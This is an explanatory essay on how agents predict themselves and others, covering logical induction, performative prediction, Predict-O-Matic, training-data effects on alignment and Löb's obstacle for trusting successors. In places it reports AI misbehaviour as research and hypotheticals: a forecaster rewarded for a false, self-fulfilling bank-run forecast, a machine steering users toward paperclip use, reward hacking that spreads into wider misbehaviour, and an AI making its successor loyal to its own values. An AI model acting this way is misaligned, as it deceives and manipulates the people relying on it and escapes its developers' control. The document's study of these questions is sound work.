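In the replacement test, the hypothesis predicts a simulation of ocean currents that also runs for twelve days on the same computer. It still has only a millisecond, because the arithmetic depends on how long the computation is, not on whose it is. Taylor reached much the same conclusion, describing the main unsolved part as the general issue of predicting aspects of large computations with little computing power.

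Predicting aspects of a computation doesn't require predicting every step. If a coin has landed heads 7,000 times in 10,000 tosses, a good learner will forecast about a 70 per cent chance of heads on the next toss. A hypothesis can predict that forecast by counting the heads, which takes around 10,000 steps, instead of replaying 10^15 steps. Similarly, an oceanographer can predict that the simulated Gulf Stream will flow north-east without running the simulation. These are exactly the kind of abstractions that the ordinary-case view describes.

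The argument supports that view about where the difficulty comes from, but it doesn't show that the difficulty is easy to overcome. The self also remains unusual in one respect, which is that it becomes a longer computation when the agent uses more computing time. A weather service that buys a computer a thousand times faster can model more of the atmosphere, because the atmosphere stays as complicated as it was. When the learner gives each hypothesis a thousand times more steps, the learner itself becomes a computation a thousand times longer, so the extra steps don't help it catch up with itself. A rival that upgraded whenever the agent did would be equally hard to catch up with, but most things that agents predict don't change in this way.

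### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent that has no time to finish a calculation faces logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what the calculation would show, and needs to assign sensible probabilities to the result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even. A person can become less uncertain about the digit just by thinking, but has to look at a tossed coin to learn how it landed.

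Standard probability theory does not allow such odds, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the digit is a 7", because the first statement is never true without the second. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

An agent can't solve this problem by starting with rough odds on every statement and updating whenever someone proves something, as Demski and Garrabrant explain. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory, so any starting point that a computer could use contains no correct hypothesis. As the proofs come in, the agent's beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates. The same thing happened to the learner that considered only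 two biased coins when the actual coin was fair.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction replaces Bayesian consistency with a weaker standard. It treats each statement in a formal mathematical language as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price represents the statement's probability, so 50 cents means 50 per cent. On each "day", a slow theorem-proving process releases more results, and the market sets new prices. Traders are programs that buy or sell shares based on these prices. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

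A trader can spot a pricing mistake without knowing any mathematics. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, the trader can buy both for 70 cents and wait for one of them to pay a dollar. A market that kept making this mistake would lose money without limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short account of the same theory, applies this reasoning to any pattern that an efficient method can detect. Some trader can profit from the pattern until the prices reflect it. If there is no efficient way of guessing the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

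Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it merges a growing list of traders into one, giving smaller stakes to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. The total gain therefore can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or one dollar. The argument that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. As long as the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices this rule doesn't change.

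The method can help the hypothesis that has only a millisecond of computing time. Suppose an efficient procedure writes down one program per day, and every program on the list eventually finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market learns to price "today's program will finish" at close to a dollar on the day the program is written down, however long it would take to run. For programs that provably never finish, the market learns to set the price close to zero.

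The large computation that an agent has to predict can also be another agent's. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about their opponent with a fixed amount of computation. If the proof search runs out of time, the program has no answer. With logical induction, the program could assign a probability to the opponent cooperating and revise it as the search continues.

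### What the market learns about itself

The prices are the output of a computation, so the market also has to price statements about them. The first of two theorems about this covers knowledge of current beliefs. It applies to any efficiently computable list with one statement, φₙ, and one price range for each day n. Let ψₙ be the statement "the price of φₙ on day n is in this range". If the price of φₙ on day n is inside the range by more than a small margin, the price of ψₙ that day is above 1 − εₙ. If it is outside the range by more than the margin, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ. Both the margin and εₙ shrink towards zero as n grows.

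For example, if a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents on day n, then a share in "that share costs between 5 and 15 cents today" should cost nearly a dollar. The theorem applies to patterns that continue day after day, and doesn't guarantee the right price for any one statement on any one day.

The other theorem deals with paradox. For each day, consider the statement "this statement's price today is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and a share in it is worth a dollar, so traders buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, the share is worthless, so they sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges on 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and it looks 80 per cent likely to be just below to all of them. The theory requires traders' orders to change smoothly with the price, because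 if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance their orders.

"Logical Induction" compares the market to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person thinks theY claim is, where Y is "You will give Y a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow." A probability of 80 per cent or more at that time would make Y false, and a lower one would make it true, so the person's probability hovers around 80 per cent as ten o'clock approaches.

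The replacement test gives a different result here than it did for the twelve-day computation. An outsider with as much computing time as the market could copy the market's calculation, read the price to enough decimal places and know whether the statement was true. The market can't use that knowledge to correct its price, because a new price might change the answer. More computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because the statement is about the market's own forecast.

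### Why both sides can claim the result

Supporters of the ordinary-case view can point out that the designers built in little of this directly. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited time. They designed their algorithm to have two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten more followed, including knowledge of its own beliefs and a form of trust in its later ones. The market has no special rule for statements about itself, and learns its own prices by the same method it uses for the digits of π. This is why Demski offered logical induction as a precedent for Wentworth's approach.

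A defender of the special-problem view can reply that the general method had self-reference built into it. The traders respond to today's prices, which in turn depend on those responses. The designers had to resolve this circularity before the market could price anything, so they required smooth orders. They attribute the market's success with paradoxes to this requirement, and argue that something like it is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself.

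The approach also has the drawback Demski mentioned, that it leaves the Bayesian framework. On any given day the market's prices can be badly inconsistent. In an example from *Logical Induction*, the market on day 17 gives a statement a probability of 1 per cent, and gives that statement together with another a probability of 12 per cent. The usual formula for conditional probability divides the second figure by the first, which would give 1,200 per cent. This is a real loss, but it is weaker evidence for the special-problem view than it looks, because uncertainty about the digits of π is enough to force even an agent that never thought about itself to leave the Bayesian framework.

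Both sides also face the problem that the theorems guarantee little about any particular day. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, it would still count as a logical inductor. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for each provable statement, the day after which its price would stay above any chosen level short of a dollar. The price of an unprovable statement settles below some such level, so checking prices against this timetable would reveal which statements were provable, and no program can do that in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A guarantee without a date doesn't help a person who has to decide on Sunday whether they will write on Thursday, or someone who needs the 87,653rd digit of π by Thursday.

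## Predictions that change what they predict

A faster computer can help someone who needs the 87,653rd digit of π, but not a forecaster whose forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a school calculates that a student has a 30 per cent chance of failing an exam, and tells her so. She studies harder, and her chance of failing drops to 24 per cent. If the school had told her 24 per cent, she would have studied a little less, and her chance of failing would have been slightly above 25 per cent.

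Let p be the announced probability of an event, and f(p) its actual probability once people have heard the announcement. The student's chance of failing might follow the rule f(p) = 0.3 − 0.2p. A *fixed point* is a value of p for which f(p) = p, so the forecast is still correct after people react to it. The school's fixed point is 25 per cent, since 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

### One correct forecast, none or several

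A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the event's probability jump. At p = 0, f(p) can't be lower than p, and at p = 1 it can't be higher, so a curve without jumps must meet the line where f(p) equals p somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. Brouwer's theorem gives the same result for forecasts over more than two outcomes and for the prices in a logical inductor.

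In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct forecasts exist even when people react to them. Perdomo (2025) recounts this history in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and points out that the 1954 proofs gave no efficient way to find such a forecast.

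Now suppose the reader of the forecast is a contrarian who makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50 per cent and prevents it otherwise. Then f(p) jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 and never equals p. For example, a forecast of 49 per cent makes the event certain, while 50 per cent makes it impossible. No announced forecast can be correct, even if the forecaster understands the contrarian perfectly.

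Randomizing partly solves the problem. Suppose a forecaster announces 49 per cent on half of the days and 51 per cent on the others, and the event happens on every 49 per cent day and no 51 per cent day. The average forecast of 50 per cent matches how often the event happens, but sorting the days by forecast shows that neither forecast matches the outcomes on its own days. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who randomizes can always match the outcomes in this averaged sense, however abruptly they respond to the forecast, and can learn to do so from experience without knowing f. The guarantee covers tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, but a test that separates 49 from 51 sharply enough can still detect the mismatch. Reflective oracles also use randomization to avoid contradiction.

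The opposite problem is having too many correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI forecasts a run with probability p, the actual chance of a run is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The last term is zero when p is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so all three are fixed points, where the forecast equals the actual chance.

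The middle forecast is unstable. If the newspaper announces 50 per cent, the actual chance is 47.6 per cent. Announcing 47.6 lowers the chance again, and if the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast, the figure falls to 10 per cent. If it starts at 70 per cent, the corrections raise the figure to 90. That leaves two stable forecasts, one that the bank will probably survive and one that it will probably fail. Each would be exactly right if printed, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, even though the choice matters a great deal to depositors.

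### A traffic map for 1,000 drivers

With Wentworth's traffic map, a crowd can behave like the contrarian without anyone meaning to. Suppose 1,000 drivers have to cross a city. The motorway takes 20 minutes and the back road takes 30, plus one minute on either road for every 50 cars using it. If the map shows the motorway as faster, and all 1,000 drivers take it, the trip takes 40 minutes, while the empty back road would have taken 30. If the map then shows the back road as faster, and everyone switches to it, the trip takes 50 minutes, while the motorway would have taken 20.

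The two routes take equally long when 750 drivers use the motorway and 250 use the back road. The motorway then takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes, and the back road takes 30 + 5 = 35. The map can produce this split by sending each driver to the motorway with a 75 per cent probability and showing everyone a forecast of 35 minutes. No driver has a reason to switch, because the other road is no faster. The number on the motorway will typically differ from 750 by about 14 cars, which changes the travel time by about 16 seconds.

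Wentworth had this solution in mind when suggesting that the map-maker randomize. It works because each driver reacts to one recommendation and none is trying to make the map wrong. Wentworth also imagines a troll in the transport department who checks the map and then closes roads to falsify it. Splitting the traffic doesn't help against the troll, who can wait for the 35-minute forecast and then close the motorway.

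### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers know the contrarian from a long argument about free will. If the world is deterministic, its present state and the laws of nature determine everything that happens later, so someone who knew both could apparently predict whatever you do next. But suppose you hear the prediction first and have a policy of doing the opposite. Ismael (2016) writes in *The Paradox of Predictability* that most of us would say we could adopt this policy and that nothing would stop us from carrying it out.

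In 1950, Karl Popper concluded from the work of the logician Kurt Gödel that self-prediction is impossible, according to an article by Takács. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued that a forecast based on the state of your brain might be out of date once you believed it, because believing it would change your brain. In 1965, Michael Scriven argued that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He described a contrarian who has the same information as the predictor, and so can repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite of whatever it gives, even without hearing the forecast.

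A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this story makes contradictory assumptions about computing time. To forecast the contrarian's action, the predictor has to work through the contrarian's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's own. The contrarian has to finish running that copy and then act on the result. Either can succeed if it has sufficiently more time than the other, but they can't both have more. This version of the paradox is therefore a case of limited computing time, and only the version in which somebody announces the forecast raises a new problem.

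A device doesn't need a mind to defeat a prediction announced to it. In a later paper, *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael asks what would happen if a predictor with perfect knowledge had to reveal its forecast to a device that acts against any forecast it is given. Such a device could be a lamp with a keypad that stays dark when someone types "on" and lights up when someone types "off".

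Any forecast typed into this lamp's keypad will be wrong. But a predictor can type "on", write "dark" on a piece of paper, and put the paper in an envelope. The written forecast will be correct. The lamp's behaviour is easy to work out, and the only impossible task is entering a true forecast into the keypad. The paradox therefore seems to reveal very little about determinism. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) likewise argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

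In a review of that paper, Dzhafarov disagreed and described an all-knowing demon who tries to predict whether he himself will move in exactly one hour. The demon knows that he can act against any prediction he makes, so he never reaches one, a condition Dzhafarov calls "predictive paralysis". Sealing the prediction in an envelope would not help, because the demon would still know what he had predicted.

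### Whether the loop belongs to selves

The difficulty comes from the forecast reaching the system it is about. In the replacement test, the loop remains if the other system hears the forecast and reacts. The difficulty doesn't depend on the system's size or on whether it is predicting itself. The bank's depositors and the 1,000 drivers are not predicting themselves, and the lamp is far simpler than anyone who might try to forecast it.

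An agent that acts on its own self-predictions can't stop them from affecting what it does, just as the person planning their week can't hide the forecast about Thursday from themselves. A software agent could have a separate component that forecasts its behaviour and sends the result to a log that only engineers read. Like the forecast in the envelope, this one wouldn't change the behaviour it predicts, but the agent couldn't use it for planning, which was the purpose of the self-prediction.

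Defenders of the ordinary-case view can take all this as support. An agent can learn the effects of a forecast as it learns the effects of anything else. A bank that has published forecasts for years has data on how depositors respond, and its rough idea of f is an abstraction like any other.

Even perfect knowledge of f doesn't tell the forecaster what to announce, which is a problem for this reading. A theory of abstraction can aim to match the truth when predictions are ordinary, but no forecast announced to the contrarian would come true, and three different forecasts would in the bank run. The special-problem view is right here that better abstraction isn't enough and that the difference is mathematical in kind. But "self-reference" is a misleading name for the source of that difference, since economists encountered it in public forecasts long before anyone worried about artificial agents.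 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, who revived the paradox of predictability in 2010, distinguished predictors embedded in the world from predictors outside it. Their description is more accurate, though even an embedded predictor has no trouble with a forecast it can keep to itself.

### What a score for accuracy rewards

Some researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems as *oracles* that make forecasts but pursue no goals of their own. In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), Demski imagines such a machine and raises the worry that a system trained only to predict might come to favour forecasts that bring themselves about. In a later discussion of the story, Demski gave the example of money, which keeps its value because everyone expects it to. If a trusted machine forecast that money would lose its value, it could disrupt that expectation.

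Whether training would favour such forecasts depends partly on how the trainers score them. The usual choice is a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. One example is squared error, which penalises a forecast of 0.9 by (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and by 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Most work on these rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

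Applied to the bank run, squared error gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI would score best by making the false and disastrous forecast that a bank run is certain. The forecast would be wrong by more than five percentage points, but it would make the run so likely that the AI's expected error would be lower than at any of the three correct forecasts. Near a fixed point, a slight exaggeration also improves the expected score, because the loss in accuracy grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from making the outcome more certain grows in proportion to it.

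Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world might react to a forecast, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. With squared error, if each one-percentage-point rise in the forecast raises the event's actual chance by half a point, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by almost 25 percentage points.

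For yes-or-no questions, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the world reacts. But such a rule penalizes the same mistake far more near some probabilities than near others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in Chan's own model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

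*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for a model whose predictions affect the data. The model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error once its effect on the data is counted. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its use produces. For example, suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening when the forecast is 50 per cent, and that chance rises by one percentage point for every five points the forecast rises. If the forecast starts at 70 per cent, the event happens 74 per cent of the time. Retraining on that data gives a forecast of 74 per cent, which raises the rate to 74.8, and repeated retraining settles at 75. That forecast is stable, and it matches how often the event happens. The optimal forecast is 83 per cent, even though the event would then happen only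 77 per cent of the time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the world reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably well behaved. If the trainers score such forecasts with a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Retraining still has to end at one of them, and in the bank's case the first forecast determines whether that is 10 or 90 per cent. At least the outcome doesn't depend on which of the two scores better.

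A stable forecast can also be nearly useless. In an example from Perdomo's later paper, the event's chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 per cent, and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 per cent and slightly more passes every test that doesn't distinguish those two numbers, yet the outcome remains a coin toss. Announcing 0 per cent would lower the event's chance to 1 per cent, so the forecast would be almost right. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them, which is what people worried about Predict-O-Matic fear.

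### Whether Predict-O-Matic needs to know about itself

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, the forum writer John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a plain predictor wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell calls a machine "dualist" if its world model may include Predict-O-Matic but treats it like any other object. A famous stock analyst who is about to call a share overvalued may realize that the column will lower the price, and look for a forecast that will still be true after publication. Maxwell thinks a machine would need extra code to do this, because it can't use a forecast it hasn't made yet as an input.

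Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training could produce self-awareness without any special code. A trained network already contains the machinery it uses to make predictions. If its data also requires it to model itself, it will hold much of the same information twice. Machine learning tends to favour simple models, so Hubinger expected the two copies to merge, leaving a model that identifies itself with the thing it is modelling. Maxwell answered that a system doesn't automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't make someone a neuroscientist. Hubinger responded that people still have very good models of themselves.

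Vanessa Kosoy's example in the same discussion makes this disagreement less important than it looks. A learner predicts either A or B in each round. When it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The learner assumes that its predictions have no effect and that A has a constant probability, which it estimates from the data. It then predicts at random, choosing A with the estimated probability.

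Suppose the learner predicts B in half of the rounds. B will happen in those rounds and in 1 per cent of the others, or 50.5 per cent of the time. The learner then raises its estimate for B and predicts it more often, which makes B more frequent again. Kosoy shows that it ends up predicting B every time. Both predictions were nearly self-fulfilling, and the learner settled on the one that was slightly more so. Positive feedback between its outputs and its data was enough to cause this, without a self-model or any search.

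Demski described a similar process in which a person often asks the machine what they are going to do and tends to follow the answer. The machine's first forecasts make the person's behaviour a little more regular, which makes the next forecasts more accurate and more influential. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may immediately forecast the behaviour the process would end in, and so do part of the search for a fixed point internally.

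Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced much of the dispute to two assumptions about how the machine is trained. If developers train it on a fixed set of past events and then stop, its forecasts can't affect the data used to score them, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably stay dualist. If they let it forecast the future and score it on what happens next, training will select whatever makes its forecasts come true. Maxwell accepted that this would lead to fixed points if the machine learned by reward, but had been thinking of the first kind of training. So the training procedure seems to matter more than whether the machine has a concept of itself.

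But even a very crude self-model can make things worse. Maxwell awarded a prize to a commenter called Bunthut for being the first to explain crisply how a dualist machine might go wrong. In Bunthut's example, a machine that wasn't built to want paperclips believes that "the metal box on your desk" always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. It doesn't need to know that it is the box. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low forecast will discourage them from protecting the records and encourage them to use paper, which needs paperclips. The machine therefore infers that the box will announce the lowest self-fulfilling figure. That figure would be correct if announced, so the machine announces it, and its belief about the box becomes true.

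Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, applies something close to the replacement test. Two predictors that don't model themselves, but receive each other's forecasts, could converge step by step on a fixed point. Preventing a machine from modelling itself therefore doesn't protect anyone if it still models other trusted predictors. Maxwell suggests asking for a forecast of what would happen if everyone ignored the machine and any others like it. This gives the forecast the same protection as the envelope, but only within the hypothetical, since people will still read the answer.

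### When the training text is about AI

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of speculation about how AI systems will behave. If a model picks up its behaviour from these descriptions, stories about AIs that deceive people could help produce such AIs. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means acting against what developers or users intended.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four language models from scratch on different text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant discarding about 9 per cent of the main training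 data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model, and AIs behaving well for the other.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

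| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Adding them raised the rate by only six points, and not at all in the scenarios without matching documents. Random answers would score 50 per cent, so the baseline model may often have had no clear preference, and the good documents may simply have taught it which kind of answer to give. But removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the rate substantially in both sets, as one would expect if that discussion does some harm.

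All four models then received the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. They also acknowledge that two-way choices in short scenarios are a simple measure, and that they lacked the resources to repeat each training run.

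The effect doesn't seem to need much of a self-model. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how the model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. A model trained on many novels about a cowardly knight will have him run away when asked to continue his story, which is ordinary prediction. When the character is an AI assistant and the model's output goes to real users, the prediction about the character is also the system's action. In this respect, a language model working as an agent is like the planner who can't hide a forecast from themselves.

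Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on tasks to get a high score (reward hacking) went on to misbehave more widely. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad character. Tice and colleagues, however, found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

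*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a model's statements about itself. The researchers collected answers to questions about itself from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They then trained the original GPT-4.1 on those answers. The newly trained model was misaligned slightly more often than the model that had written the answers. The increase came from its actions as an agent rather than from what it said. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

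The researchers warn that misalignment could spread this way among AI systems that read one another's output. They also say the result might be a case of *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another's traits from text that doesn't mention them. If so, the misaligned model's answers about gardening might have had the same effect as its answers about itself. Training separate copies of the original model on equal amounts of each kind of text would show how much the self-description contributes.

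## Trusting and changing one's own reasoning

In those experiments, researchers chose the training data and could inspect the resulting model before anyone used it. An agent that edits its own code or builds a successor must itself judge the new version, and it can't do so by working out everything the new version will do. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that if a parent program could work out its successor's choice in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

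Engineers can verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but nobody could list in advance the decisions an AI general would make in running a whole war. The parent agent has to judge such a successor by the way it reasons. Similarly, a chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without predicting any of the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It gives rise to the Vingean reflection problem that Daniel and Taylor left unsolved.

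### Löb's theorem

Formal proof looks like a good way to judge reasoning, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases. People already use it for software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots. Suppose that an agent relies on a consistent proof system T, which is a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Let □P stand for "P has a proof in T". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

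> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P has a proof in T, then P is true". Anyone who relies on T seems to accept this for every P. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove □P → P only if T can prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, built with the same trick as a quine. S is the sentence "If S has a proof in T, then P", or □S → P. Assume that T proves □P → P. The argument then has five steps:

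1. If S had a proof in T, T could also verify that proof, and so prove □S. From S and □S together, T could prove P.
2. T contains enough arithmetic to carry out step 1 itself, so T proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with the assumption □P → P, T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is the sentence S, so T has now proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, T proves □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

If P is the false statement "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T never proves P, or equivalently that T is consistent. A consistent system can't prove that 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

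### A successor with the same axioms

Suppose a program controls a reservoir's floodgates and may act only after proving in T that the action is safe for the town downstream. It could hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. Handing over control is itself an action, so the old program must first prove in T that the handover is safe.

By reading the new program's code, the old one can prove that the new program will choose a gate setting b only if T proves that b is safe:

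> new program chooses b → □(b is safe)

To approve the handover, it has to prove something slightly different:

> new program chooses b → b is safe

The missing step is □(b is safe) → b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for settings that it can already prove safe. For each setting the new program might choose, the old program would therefore have to find a safety proof or work through the new program's reasoning to rule the setting out, which is the work the handover was supposed to save.

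Requiring every later program to also act only on proofs doesn't help. The old program can verify that its successor will obey this rule, but it can't prove that a proof in T guarantees safety. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference page, calls this inability to trust a successor that shares one's axioms the *Löbian obstacle*.

### Counting down from level 3

The usual workaround is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 has all the axioms of T0, plus the axiom "if T0 proves P, then P is true" for every statement P. T2 adds the same kind of axiom about T1, and T3 adds it about T2. None of these systems has such an axiom about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule them out.

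A floodgate program that uses T3 can now approve a successor that uses T2. It proves that the successor will choose b only if T2 proves b safe, and its extra axiom lets it conclude from such a proof that b is safe. The successor lacks that axiom, so unlike the first program, it can't prove that T2 is consistent or approve another program that uses T2, even an exact copy of itself for a neighbouring reservoir.

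| Level | Strongest successor it can approve | What it has lost compared with the level above | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Level 2 | (starting point) | 3 |
| 2 | Level 1 | Any general assurance that T2's proofs are true | 2 |
| 1 | Level 0 | Any general assurance that T1's proofs are true | 1 |
| 0 | None that it would have to trust on the strength of its proofs | Any general assurance that T0's proofs are true | 0 |

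The program at level 0 can still open a gate to a particular setting after proving that setting safe, but it can't hand control to anything whose choices it hasn't checked. Starting at level 1,000 would allow 1,000 handovers, but each successor would still have weaker axioms than its parent, even if it had a much faster computer. Soares and Fallenstein report that work on simple logical models has produced partial solutions to this obstacle.

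### Which reasoners the obstacle blocks

In the replacement test, the floodgate program considers handing over to a program that another company wrote in another programming language and that also relies on T. The formula it cannot prove is the same, so Löb's theorem blocks this handover too. The theorem also blocks a handover to any program with stronger axioms, because trusting everything the stronger system proves would include trusting everything T proves.

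The size and speed of the computers don't affect which programs the T3 program can trust. It can trust a T2 program running on a computer a million times larger than its own, but not a T3 program running on a slow phone. The obstacle is therefore mathematical, and more memory or better abstraction wouldn't remove it. The self-reference behind it belongs to the proof system, though, because the proof of Löb's theorem requires reasoning in T about proofs in T, regardless of which computer finds them.

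Trusting its own reasoning is a special problem for an agent mainly because the agent can't avoid it. An agent can choose to hire only contractors with weaker axioms, but any plan that extends beyond today relies on its own later reasoning, which normally uses the axioms it has now. Outside engineers who accept T1 can vouch for a T0 program immediately, although the program can't vouch for itself.

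### Trust without proof

Defenders of the ordinary-case view can reply that people trust their own reasoning because of its track record, not because they have proved it sound. They trust their mental arithmetic because it has usually matched the calculator, and they trust a weather forecaster whose forecasts have usually been right. A learner could trust its future self, or a successor, on the same basis.

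Löb's theorem concerns systems that assert □P → P outright. A reasoner who expects to be right about 99 of every 100 statements held with 99 per cent confidence isn't asserting that any particular one is true. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that many of the logical obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem itself fails for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, who is usually counted among those who see self-modelling as a special problem, has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. Demski explained in a reply beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious.

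A track record gives weaker assurance than a proof, however. If a program has made 10,000 decisions without an error, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 errors in the next million decisions. Small risks also accumulate over repeated changes. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving an agent's goals, the goals have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

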